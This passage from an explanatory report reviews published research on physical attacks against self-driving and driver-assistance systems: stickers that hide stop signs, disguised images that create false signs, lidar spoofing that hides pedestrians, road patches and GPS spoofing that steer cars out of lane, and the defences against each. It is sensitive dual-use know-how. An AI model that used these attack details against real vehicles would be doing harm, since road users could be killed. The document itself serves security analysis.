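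The results for YOLO v5 show that the share of frames in which a detector is fooled is a poor guide to whether the car will stop. The original attack on YOLO v2 fooled the detector in 71.2% of frames but caused no violations. The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in only 62.3% of frames, yet at 35 mph it made the car run the stop line every time, because it hid the sign in almost every frame between 20 and 35 metres. The redesigned attacks also worked better at higher speeds, at which a collision would do more harm.

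Even if the car runs the stop sign, a collision happens only if somebody is crossing the junction at that moment and the driving AI fails to avoid them. The stickers do not prevent the AI from detecting a truck coming from the side.

Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that makes detectors overlook the wearer. In simulation, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and about 82% with a redesigned one, so the reassuring result for stop signs does not carry over to pedestrians. A car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) that did not brake at all would hit the person at that speed, where the risk of death is about 19% on Monfort and Mueller's curve and 43% on Hussain and colleagues' curve.

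These results come from a simulator and from detectors released between about 2016 and 2020. The attacker also knew the detector's inner workings, which makes an attack much easier to design. Wang and colleagues point out that a car could check its camera against a laser sensor, which would make a pedestrian harder to hide.

Later research has kept the focus on the whole vehicle. *AdROD* (2026) tests a defence in closed loop and sorts outcomes into safe stops, marginal stops on or just over the line, and missed stops. One version of the defence reacts only after the tracked sign has been missing for several frames. At higher speeds this delay uses up more of the distance the car needs to brake, so the defence may recover the sign too late. *ReasonBreak* (2026) concludes that, for newer driving models, errors measured outside a closed loop do not fully capture the danger.

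### Tests on four production cars

Ningfei Wang, who led the 2023 study, next tested cars that anyone can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four of these five car models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they do not reveal which one they left out.

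Two of the four cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs (one car did both), so the team had five functions to attack. They tried three published attack methods on each, in two versions, making 30 combinations. An outsider does not normally know what software a production car runs, so the team designed the attacks on public detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a multi-storey car park, and counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign.

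In 28 of the 30 combinations, every attempt failed. In the other two, all three attempts succeeded, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research model to another.

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car. One used a method that had carried over to other research models only 18.9% of the time, while the method that carried over most often, at 89.8%, failed on every car. Results on research models were therefore a poor guide to what would work on a production car. A criminal could not have known in advance which car would be vulnerable, but could have found out by testing, as the researchers did.

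The team ran each combination three times, so it could have missed a weak attack in any one of them, but very unlikely in all 28. The team estimated that its findings apply to at least a third of the US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car the five brands sold, and the team tested one model from each of four brands. The test also covered only what the dashboard displayed. In many cars the display only informs the driver, who still has to stop.

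### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars store a sign once they have recognised it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds in every run, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for three seconds at most. The three cars cleared the sign from memory only after passing its position.

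Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose that the software gets *m* separate looks at a sign, each long enough to store it, and that an attack fools each look with probability *x*, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single correct look puts the sign into memory:

P(hidden) = xᵐ

To create a false sign, the attack needs to succeed only once. It fails only if every look is correct, which has a probability of (1 − x)ᵐ:

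P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of fooling the detector on each of 20 looks, they will fool it every time, and so hide a sign, in only 12% of cases (0.9²⁰). Making a false sign appear takes only one fooled look, so the same chance per look would almost certainly produce one. Even a 10% chance per look would produce a false sign 88% of the time.

| Chance of fooling each look | Hidden for 5 looks | Hidden for 20 looks | False sign within 5 looks | False sign within 20 looks |
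|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of looks depends on speed. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, so a car that can store a sign in one second gets roughly 20 looks. At 30 mph, it covers the same distance in less than four seconds and gets about four looks. An attack that fools 90% of looks would then hide the sign 66% of the time. The slow speed on the car park roof may therefore have made the cars seem better protected than they would be in traffic. But one second was the shortest time the team tried, and a car that needs only a fifth of a second would get nearly 20 looks even at 30 mph.

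An attack's success also varies with distance, so Wang and colleagues multiplied the measured rates for each distance instead of averaging them. This lowered the success rate of the attack on YOLO v2 from an average of 56.8% to 6.6%, mainly because the attack rarely worked between five and ten metres from the sign. The calculation is right for a dashboard display but too optimistic for braking, since a car travelling at 30 mph that first recognises a stop sign from seven metres away will cross the line even if it remembers the sign.

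The assumption that looks are independent is also doubtful. If the stickers had a separate 90% chance of fooling the detector at each look, the chance of three successful runs in a row, with 20 looks each, would be about 0.2%. Yet the vulnerable car failed in all six runs with the two successful attacks, even though it had sign memory. The stickers probably fooled it more or less continuously, as expected if consecutive frames look alike. The one car without memory resisted every attack. Memory can explain why hiding a sign is difficult in general, but not why these four cars differed.

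### False signs

Attackers would probably do better to create false signs than to hide real ones. Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, taking memory into account. When the attacker knew the detector, the estimated success rate was 45.1% for the hiding attack and 87.6% for the false sign. When the attacker didn't know the detector, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%. On a plain frame count, the hiding attack had scored higher in both cases.

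Later tests on real cars support this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that sign-recognition software classifies as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past the pictures, ten times per scenario. A false 5 km/h speed limit or "children crossing" sign appeared on the cars' displays in 97% of runs. That is far higher than the 6.67% for hidden signs, but memory alone does not explain the difference, because the cars and the attack methods also differed.

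Ma and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in a simulator. The car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs with the new method and in none of the runs with three earlier methods. Distance again explained the difference. The detector recognised the new method's picture from 30 metres away, but it recognised the picture from one of the earlier methods only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. A single detection is enough to put a false sign in the car's memory, but it has to come early enough for the car to react.

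The pictures are not especially well disguised. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought they saw the real sign in them, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. An odd-looking advertisement may still attract less attention than a damaged stop sign, and the attacker does not have to touch any official sign.

An attack can send a car into a junction by hiding a stop sign, or make it stop where nobody expects it to by showing a false one. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision. They did not test this on a road, and a well-designed driving system would reject such a limit if its map gave 100 km/h. But it could not reject every unexpected sign, because it has to obey temporary ones at roadworks. In cars that only display the limit, the driver would probably ignore the false one.

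### The knocked-over sign

Long before the tests on production cars, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) at Google Brain and Princeton questioned in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* whether anyone would bother with stickers. They pointed out that a vandal could put a bag over the stop sign or knock it over, and they included a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

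Their second point is that a self-driving car has to cope with missing and undetected signs anyway. Signs blow over in storms, some junctions lack a sign they ought to have, and detectors overlook some signs that are in plain view. A car that can approach a junction safely without seeing a stop sign can also cope with a stickered one. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted the value of making a detector resist tiny changes to a sign if doing so made it worse at recognising ordinary signs.

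A missing stop sign can kill. In Florida in 1996, three teenagers died when a truck hit their car at a junction where someone had taken down the stop sign. That crash involved a human driver, though, and no sticker attack on a road sign is known to have killed anyone.

Defenders of the research reply that stickers are less conspicuous. Eykholt and colleagues designed theirs to look like graffiti, which people often see and ignore. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) argues that road users will eventually notice a covered sign. Human drivers can't see a fallen sign either, so somebody is likely to report it, but they can still read a stickered one and have no reason to complain. An attack that lasts for weeks could affect many more cars than one that lasts for an afternoon. But if the first few automated cars run the sign, their operator will probably investigate, with the stickers as evidence.

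*SLAP* (2020) answers the objection differently. Its attack briefly projects a pattern of light onto the sign, so the attacker can target one vehicle and leave nothing behind. Stickers would affect every passing car and make passengers suspicious. This answer is better because nobody can knock a sign over for one car and put it back for the next. However, the answer applies only to an attacker who wants to harm a particular person and is prepared to wait near the junction, and such an attacker has simpler methods.

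Gilmer and colleagues are largely right about attacks that hide signs. Putting stickers on a stop sign takes more skill than vandalism and works less reliably, and either way the car reaches a junction without detecting a sign. A map that includes stop signs would protect against both.

The objection is weaker for false signs. The crude equivalent is putting up a real stop sign in the wrong place, but most human drivers would see it and slow down along with the automated cars. A disguised picture affects only the automated car, so the driver behind it sees no reason to brake and may be unable to stop in time, particularly in a loaded truck.

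## Hiding an obstacle from a laser sensor at 60 km/h

Many driverless vehicles carry lidar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light. It detects a person by shape and position, not colour, so stickers and printed patterns generally have little effect on it. Attackers can interfere with it by shining light into the sensor. In tests presented in February 2025, researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan hid a pedestrian from a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h. They also made a self-driving vehicle run into a dummy car at walking pace, but did not make one crash at speed.

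### How lidar measures distance

A lidar sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is half the delay *t* multiplied by the speed of light *c*:

d = ct/2

A laser pulse that reflects off a person 20 metres away returns to the sensor after about 133 billionths of a second. The sensor sends pulses in many directions, and each echo adds one point to a three-dimensional map called a point cloud. A detector then picks out groups of points shaped like a car or a person.

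A lidar may mistake light from elsewhere for the echo of its own laser. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidar models and distinguished two effects. If the false light arrives at the right moments, it adds points where there is nothing, and enough of them look like an obstacle, which can make a car brake. If it displaces the real echoes, the points on a real object scatter or disappear, and the detector no longer finds the object. Hiding an object is usually more dangerous, because the car may drive into it.

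### The sensor test

Most earlier researchers had attacked stationary lidars, and the fastest target in a physical test had moved at 5 km/h. Aiming at a small sensor on a fast car is hard because an error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at 100 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that aims automatically and used it from the roadside against a car up to 110 metres away.

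A person drove the car along a private road, four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane for safety. The team then measured how often a detector released by the lidar's manufacturer failed to find the pedestrian:

| Distance to pedestrian | Detected without an attack | Hidden by the attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% |
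| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% |

The attack therefore hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. It worked at least as well at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h.

The percentages come from few measurements. A car at 60 km/h covers ten metres in 0.6 seconds. If the lidar scanned ten times a second, a common rate, four runs would produce about 24 scans for each row of the table. A rate of 96% would then mean that the attack failed in one scan. That is enough data to show that the attack works, but not to give a precise success rate.

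These figures measure only component-level success. But unlike the best-known attacks on stop signs, this one worked throughout the distance in which a car has to start braking. A tracker would not help much, because it cannot track a pedestrian the detector has not yet found. Within the last 20 metres, the detector found the pedestrian in only 15% of scans, so a tracker that needs four detections in a row, like the one in Baidu's Apollo software, might never register the pedestrian.

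### The closed-loop test

In the second test, Sato and colleagues placed an inflatable dummy the size of an SUV in the path of a small development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short. Under attack, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it at about 5 km/h, a speed the team chose to avoid damage. They do not report a success rate over repeated runs.

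The low speed made aiming easier, but it also meant the attack had to hide the dummy almost until contact. A vehicle travelling at 5 km/h can stop within about 15 centimetres, so even a detection in the last metre would probably have prevented the collision.

Together, the tests make a crash at 60 km/h plausible for a vehicle that relies on lidar. In one, an attacker hid a person from the lidar on a fast car until it was too late to stop. In the other, a complete driving system hit an object that its lidar had not reported. But the tests used different vehicles, lidars and detection methods, and a human was driving the faster car. The team thinks such a crash is very likely feasible and says its test site was unsuitable for trying one.

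In a 2023 simulation, Sato and colleagues had Apollo drive towards a stationary car at 40 km/h and removed lidar points, based on measurements from real lidars. For three of the four lidar models, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs if the attack began 18 metres or more from the stationary car. If it began at ten metres, the vehicle crashed in at most one of ten runs, presumably because it was already braking. The vehicle never crashed with the fourth model, which had a defence called pulse fingerprinting.

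The attack also has practical limits. It assumes a straight, flat road, though roads with fast traffic often are. According to Sato and colleagues' conference slides, the equipment cost more than $12,000 and took a lot of engineering work. The attack causes harm only if a real obstacle is in the lane at the right moment.

### What late detection does to a pedestrian

At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 19.8 metres to stop. If a hidden pedestrian reappears ten metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it hits them at

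√(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 10) ≈ 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h.

If the pedestrian never reappears, the car hits them at 60 km/h. The table gives the risk of death on the lowest and highest of the three curves introduced earlier. The last column shows the impact speed if the software takes half a second to start braking.

| Pedestrian reappears at | Impact speed, immediate braking | Risk of death, Monfort and Mueller | Risk of death, Hussain and colleagues | Impact speed, half-second delay |
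|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 km/h | – | – | 38 km/h |
| 15 m | 30 km/h | 1% | 5% | 49 km/h |
| 10 m | 42 km/h | 4% | 15% | 57 km/h |
| 5 m | 52 km/h | 12% | 33% | 60 km/h |
| Never | 60 km/h | 27% | 53% | 60 km/h |

Detecting the pedestrian ten metres ahead reduces the risk of death by more than two thirds on either curve, but only if the car brakes immediately. If braking starts half a second late, the car travels 8.3 of those ten metres at full speed, and almost all of the benefit is lost. With that delay, the car needs about 28 metres to stop. An attacker could therefore cause a collision by hiding the pedestrian only until the car was 20 metres away, although the car might still steer around them if there were room.

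The same late detection is worse in a heavy truck. The loaded truck from the earlier example needs 85 metres to stop from 105 km/h. If an attack worked at that speed and the truck detected a stationary car only 20 metres ahead, it would hit the car at about 92 km/h. Nobody has tested this, and the measurements at 60 km/h began only 70 metres from the pedestrian.

### Defences inside the lidar

Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when a false echo has to arrive. This makes it hard to create a convincing false object. In the 2023 study, Sato and colleagues strongly recommended random timing because it is effective and does not reduce the lidar's range. They also rated it highly against attacks that hide objects, but their own simulation casts doubt on that rating, because one of the lidars whose vehicle crashed in every run had random timing.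 Random timing hinders these attacks less because hiding an object does not require precise control over where the false points appear.

Pulse fingerprinting offers more protection. The lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and rejects echoes with the wrong gap. In the 2023 tests, the attack still fooled one detector up to 32% of the time, but it caused no simulated crashes.

The 2025 study introduced a stronger attack that hid a whole car from a fingerprinted lidar in a stationary outdoor test, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres and 87% of the time between 30 and 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. Sato and colleagues explain that their equipment sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's signal, which it needed to time the attack.

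Even that 50% may not be due to the attack. Without any interference, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of scans at that distance. The test therefore does not show that the attack can defeat fingerprinting near a fast car's braking distance. It also does not show that fingerprinting would have saved the pedestrian, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in about half of its scans is a poor basis for emergency braking.

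A more complex fingerprint would be harder to imitate, but eye safety limits how much laser power a lidar can emit. Dividing the same power among *N* pulses reduces the lidar's range to roughly 1/√N of the original. Four pulses instead of one would halve the range, leaving a fast vehicle less distance to stop. Manufacturers added both random timing and fingerprinting mainly to keep lidars from interfering with each other, so they may not have chosen the settings that best resist an attacker.

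If a vehicle had several lidars, an attacker would have to deal with each one that can detect the obstacle. This may protect the vehicle less than the number of sensors suggests. Sato and colleagues point out that lidars interfere with one another when they scan the same area, so only one is likely to cover a given part of the road. An attacker could also use several devices at once.

Software could recognise the attack because it leaves an unusual random scatter of points. The vehicle could then treat its lidar as unreliable in that direction and slow down, even without identifying what was there. This would lower the impact speed and give the other sensors more time. Attackers could exploit this response to slow traffic, but on most roads that is much less dangerous than hiding a pedestrian.

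### Checking lidar against cameras and radar

Light aimed at a lidar does not necessarily affect a camera or a radar, which detects objects with radio waves. The most obvious defence is therefore to combine data from all three, which is known as sensor fusion. How much this helps depends on what the vehicle does when its sensors give conflicting readings.

Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the lidar 96% of the time and the camera independently misses 5% of pedestrians. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a person would miss about 4.8% of them (0.96 × 0.05). A car that brakes only when both do would miss at least 96%. The first rule is much safer against hidden obstacles, but it makes the car brake for every false detection by either sensor, which can cause a rear-end collision.

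The choice is harder because a camera may miss a real object in the dark or behind another vehicle, so disagreement between the sensors does not prove an attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that exploit this ambiguity. They use mirrors instead of lasers to remove objects from a lidar's point cloud or add false ones. A false object that appears in the lidar data but not in the camera image could look like a routine camera failure.

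Many fusion models learn from data how much weight to give each sensor instead of applying a fixed rule, and they may learn to depend on one sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the fusion relies mainly on lidar and the attack continues without long gaps while the vehicle is close to the object.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, measured this dependence by simulating attacks on recordings from Waymo's vehicles. They tested nine academic detectors, none of them Waymo's own. The attack removed lidar points around another vehicle but left the camera images untouched. A detector that combined camera and lidar still lost the vehicle in 68% to 100% of cases, depending on how wide an area the attack covered. Four detectors that used one lidar scan at a time and no camera lost it in 71% to 100% of cases, so the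 camera added very little protection.

Those rates probably overstate the danger on a road. The team counted a vehicle as hidden unless the detector's box and the vehicle's true box overlapped by at least 70% of their combined volume. A box slightly out of place would therefore count as a success for the attacker but could still make a car brake. The rates also leave out scans in which the simulated attack failed to start. The comparison between detectors is more reliable because the same rules applied to all of them.

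Combining several scans helped more than the camera did in some settings, but detectors that did this still lost the vehicle in 50% to 100% of cases. They relied mainly on the latest scan. One that combined four scans failed about 47% of the time after a single attacked scan and about 90% once the attack had affected all four. When the attack stopped, its failure rate fell to about 15% at the next scan. A short interruption in the attack can therefore let a detector find the obstacle again quickly, though not necessarily early enough for the car to stop.

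Radar may not be a dependable backup for cameras either. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine the two, using recorded data and disturbing one sensor at a time. Even moderate disturbance of the camera images badly reduced the models' ability to detect objects or judge distances, although the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar had much less effect. Camera images contain far more detail than radar data, and the models relied on that detail. Zhou and colleagues suggest designing models to estimate how reliable each sensor is at any moment and rely more on the better one.

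An attacker may also try to fool two kinds of sensor at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) dates the first physical attack of this kind to 2021, when researchers 3D-printed objects whose shape misled both cameras and lidar. The objects evaded every fusion detector tested. UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) gives the example of a traffic cone designed so that a car would drive through it. But this attack hides only the specially made object, so an attacker could not use it to hide a passing pedestrian. The survey also describes a 2022 attack that sent false signals to the lidar alone and defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, including some that combined lidar with a camera.

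Stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing two views of a scene as a person does with two eyes, can also be fooled. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that simple repeating patterns could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away to one commercial stereo camera. That is the whole braking distance of a car at 60 km/h, so a vehicle could detect an obstacle and still start braking too late. The researchers also tested the attack on a model that combines a stereo camera with lidar.

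Extra sensors still offer some protection. Attacking lidar, cameras and radar together is harder than attacking only one, and the attack has to keep their readings consistent as the vehicle moves. The tests show that this protection depends on the software being able to act on a warning from one sensor when the others detect nothing.

### What is known about robotaxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses several kinds of sensor. It argues that cameras alone are not enough, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a mixture of sensors indispensable. That driving experience is good evidence about ordinary driving, but it provides little evidence of how the vehicles would respond if someone deliberately interfered with their lidar.

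No researchers are publicly known to have made a current robotaxi crash by hiding an obstacle from it. In 2023 Sato and colleagues could not test Waymo's lidars because the company does not sell them on the open market. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own defences. Before publishing it, the team informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies working on self-driving vehicles, according to the conference slides. One carmaker asked for more time to investigate the effects.

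The wider research has the same gap. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that only a few targeted sensor fusion and that real-world testing was limited. A useful test would drive a complete vehicle, with all its sensors working, along a closed road at increasing speeds towards a soft dummy hidden from its lidar. This would show whether the cameras and radar make the vehicle brake in time, which a recorded data set or a test of the lidar alone cannot show.

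## Steering a car out of its lane faster than a driver can react

An attack on steering moves the vehicle towards the barrier, ditch or oncoming traffic beside it, so it depends less on chance than hiding a sign or a pedestrian, which does harm only if someone happens to be in the way. In the best-known experiment, a vehicle steered by a driver-assistance system reached the lane line after about 0.9 seconds, well under the 2.5 seconds the researchers assumed a driver needs to react.

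### How lane centring works

Automated lane centring is a Level 2 feature that keeps a car in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works in three steps. First, a model finds the left and right lane lines in the front camera's image, and the software fits a curve to each. The software then draws a path midway between the curves and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Finally, the car turns its wheels towards that angle, a small amount at a time.

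The limit on each steering change protects the car against isolated errors. At 72 km/h, an error in one frame can shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm. To push the car out of its lane, an attack has to fool the model in frame after frame, even as the car's turning changes the camera's view. If it succeeds, the basic design can't steer the car back, because it locates the middle of the lane only from the lane curves, which are now false.

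### Ninety centimetres on each side

A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. If it points away from the lane's direction by an angle *θ*, its sideways speed is its forward speed *v* multiplied by sin *θ*, and it reaches the line after

t = 0.9/(v sin θ)

| Angle | Sideways speed at 50 km/h | Time to the line | Sideways speed at 105 km/h | Time to the line |
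|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.12 m/s | 7.4 s | 0.25 m/s | 3.5 s |
| 1° | 0.24 m/s | 3.7 s | 0.51 m/s | 1.8 s |
| 2° | 0.48 m/s | 1.9 s | 1.02 m/s | 0.9 s |
| 4° | 0.97 m/s | 0.9 s | 2.03 m/s | 0.4 s |

A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react is too late to keep the car in its lane if it moves sideways faster than 0.36 m/s, about a quarter of walking pace. At 105 km/h, a car reaches that sideways speed when it points 0.7° away from the direction of the lane.

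In practice a car builds up its sideways speed gradually. With a steady sideways acceleration *a*, it covers the 0.9 m to the line in √(2 × 0.9/*a*) seconds, so 0.29 m/s², only 3% of gravity, takes it there in 2.5 seconds. Engineers cannot simply forbid stronger steering, because a car needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r* to follow a bend of radius *r* at speed *v*. At 105 km/h, that limit would rule out every bend with a radius under about 3 km.

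Sato and colleagues based their figures on a Toyota RAV4, which, including its mirrors, has 0.735 metres of room on each side in a motorway lane and 0.285 metres in a narrow local one. Many vehicles have less room. For example, a truck of the maximum US width, 2.6 metres, has 0.5 metres on each side in a 3.6-metre lane.

The harm depends on what the vehicle hits. Suppose a 2,000 kg car crosses the centre line and hits a 36-tonne truck head-on, both travelling at 80 km/h. If they lock together, they continue at about 72 km/h in the truck's direction. The car's velocity changes by 152 km/h almost at once, which few people would survive. A car that scrapes along a motorway barrier at a shallow angle loses much less speed, and its occupants usually fare far better.

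### A dirty patch of road

In work presented at a security conference in 2021, Sato and colleagues designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair but bends the lane lines that a car's model detects. They tested it on a December 2019 version of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. They used 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half from motorways and half from local roads, and tried to steer the car once to the left and once to the right in each clip.

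In this simplified closed-loop test, the team drew the patch into recorded images, calculated how the car would steer, and shifted the following images to match, so no car drove over a real patch. An attack succeeded if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks did, depending on how visible the patch was. Drawing false white lines over the same area succeeded 2.5% to 54% of the time, depending on the length, compared with 66% to 100% for the patch.

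A careful driver might see the patch coming and take over, so the team showed 100 people a series of pictures from the driver's seat. Even with the most conspicuous patch, fewer than 25% said they would take over just before it began to affect the car. With the two less visible versions, the share who said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane was about as low as with a clean repair. But this was an online survey using still images, and a driver on the road would have more reason to be careful.

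The next test used a real OpenPilot camera in front of a printed road at one-twelfth scale. The patch changed the software's chosen steering angle from 0.9° right to 24.5° left, close to the 23.4° left the team had calculated. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all ten runs from each of 18 starting positions.

Finally, the team drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. They fed the false lane data from the simulation into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack, five times with its front and five times with its side. In ten runs without the attack, it never touched them.

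The Camry's safety features did not help. The lane departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota had set it to brake only when a collision was extremely likely. Cardboard also reflects little radar, so the brakes might have responded to a real parked car. The test is therefore good evidence that the steering error can cause a collision, but weaker evidence that emergency braking would fail to prevent one.

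No test combined a real patch, a real road and a moving car. The attackers knew the software in detail, and patches designed for one version of the lane model worked on other versions only 63% of the time on average. The team tried five simple defences that filter the camera image, but whenever a filter left normal driving unharmed, at least 99% of attacks still succeeded.

### The Tesla test of 2019

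*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, had already reported that stickers on the road made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane. This was a physical attack on a car that anyone could buy, so in that respect it is stronger evidence than the patch study.

But Sato and colleagues point out that the stickers were placed where the road had no lane lines, a condition lane centring isn't designed for. Their poor results with false white lines suggest that short stickers would have much less effect on a properly marked road. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, Keen Lab itself had first concluded that Tesla's lane recognition "has good robustness" against worn or broken lines. The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*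 reports Tesla's reply that the researchers had altered the car's physical surroundings, and adds that it was up to the driver to step in.

Keen Lab also steered a Tesla Model S with a wireless gamepad, even while Autopilot was off. The team had first broken into the Autopilot computer, so this test is more like the Jeep attack than the sticker attack.

### False satellite positions

Many driverless vehicles keep to their lane mainly by comparing their position with a detailed map. They combine satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar, and weight each source by its uncertainty. In one dimension, the update is

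new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate), where K = P/(P + R).

*P* is the variance of the estimate and *R* is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 5 cm and the satellite position one of 15 cm. Then K is 25/250, or 0.1, and a satellite position 30 cm off shifts the estimate by only 3 cm. A statistical test usually rejects measurements that are too far from the estimate, in this example by more than 31 cm. If the standard deviation of the estimate grows to 15 cm, K rises to 0.5 and the same false position shifts the estimate by 15 cm.

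In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found that attackers could use false satellite signals to exploit periods of uncertain positioning in Baidu's Apollo system. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, the best attack shifted the calculated position by only 7.6 cm. On a real recording, three quarters of ten-second attacks shifted it by less than the 0.9 metres needed to leave a local road. In the others, the error could grow exponentially until the software rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers. The vehicle then steers to correct an error that does not exist and drifts in the opposite direction.

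The researchers tested an attack designed around this effect on six recorded drives. If the attacker could sustain it for two minutes, the best settings took the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of cases and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. The attacks took about 30 seconds on average. When the team had to choose the settings in advance, the rates fell to 84% and 81%. Random false positions almost never worked.

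These figures come from recordings, so no vehicle left a road. For five of the six drives, the team had no suitable map for the lidar and used perfect lidar positions instead, which should have made the attack harder. In systems of this design, perception detects obstacles, but localisation alone determines whether the vehicle is in its lane, so the cameras could detect every obstacle correctly without preventing the error.

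### Waiting for the riskiest moment

An attacker who has already broken into the software can choose when to act. In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues simulated malicious software that altered OpenPilot's commands only at certain moments, such as when the car was already near a lane edge or another vehicle. The malicious software kept each command within OpenPilot's normal safety limits.

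The timed attacks created a hazard in 83.4% of 1,440 runs and an accident in 44.5%. Attacks with random timing and duration created a hazard in 39.8% of runs. The system gave no warning for 99.7% of the hazards from the timed attacks. Attacks on steering were the most effective, creating a hazard after about 1.4 seconds on average. But the result depended heavily on the road layout. Steering right led to an accident in every run because the car started near a guardrail on that side, while the same subtle attack to the left caused one accident in 240 runs.

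A simulated alert driver prevented just one hazard, partly because of how the team built the driver. It responded only to warnings, speeding or commands beyond the normal limits, and the attack avoided all of these. A real person would also notice a guardrail getting closer. The steering result is more convincing because, even with cruder commands that the driver could notice, the car reached a hazard well before the assumed 2.5-second reaction time was over. Hazards from crude acceleration commands developed more slowly, and the driver prevented 83% of them.

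The study left out emergency braking. It therefore cannot show whether automatic brakes would have prevented the accidents.

### When a driver can act in time

Safety engineers rate controllability separately from severity, and here it depends on a few tenths of a second. Sato and colleagues took their 2.5-second reaction time from a California driving handbook, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. British guidance uses three seconds. According to Zhou and colleagues, OpenPilot's designers allow less time, requiring only that the system take at least one second to deviate significantly from its path so that the driver can correct a wrong steering command.

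The handbook figure is for braking, and a driver holding the wheel may feel it turn and respond sooner. If that driver needed only the 0.75 seconds for acting, they might respond just before the average patch attack steered the car out of its lane. A driver who trusts the system may take much longer. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working.

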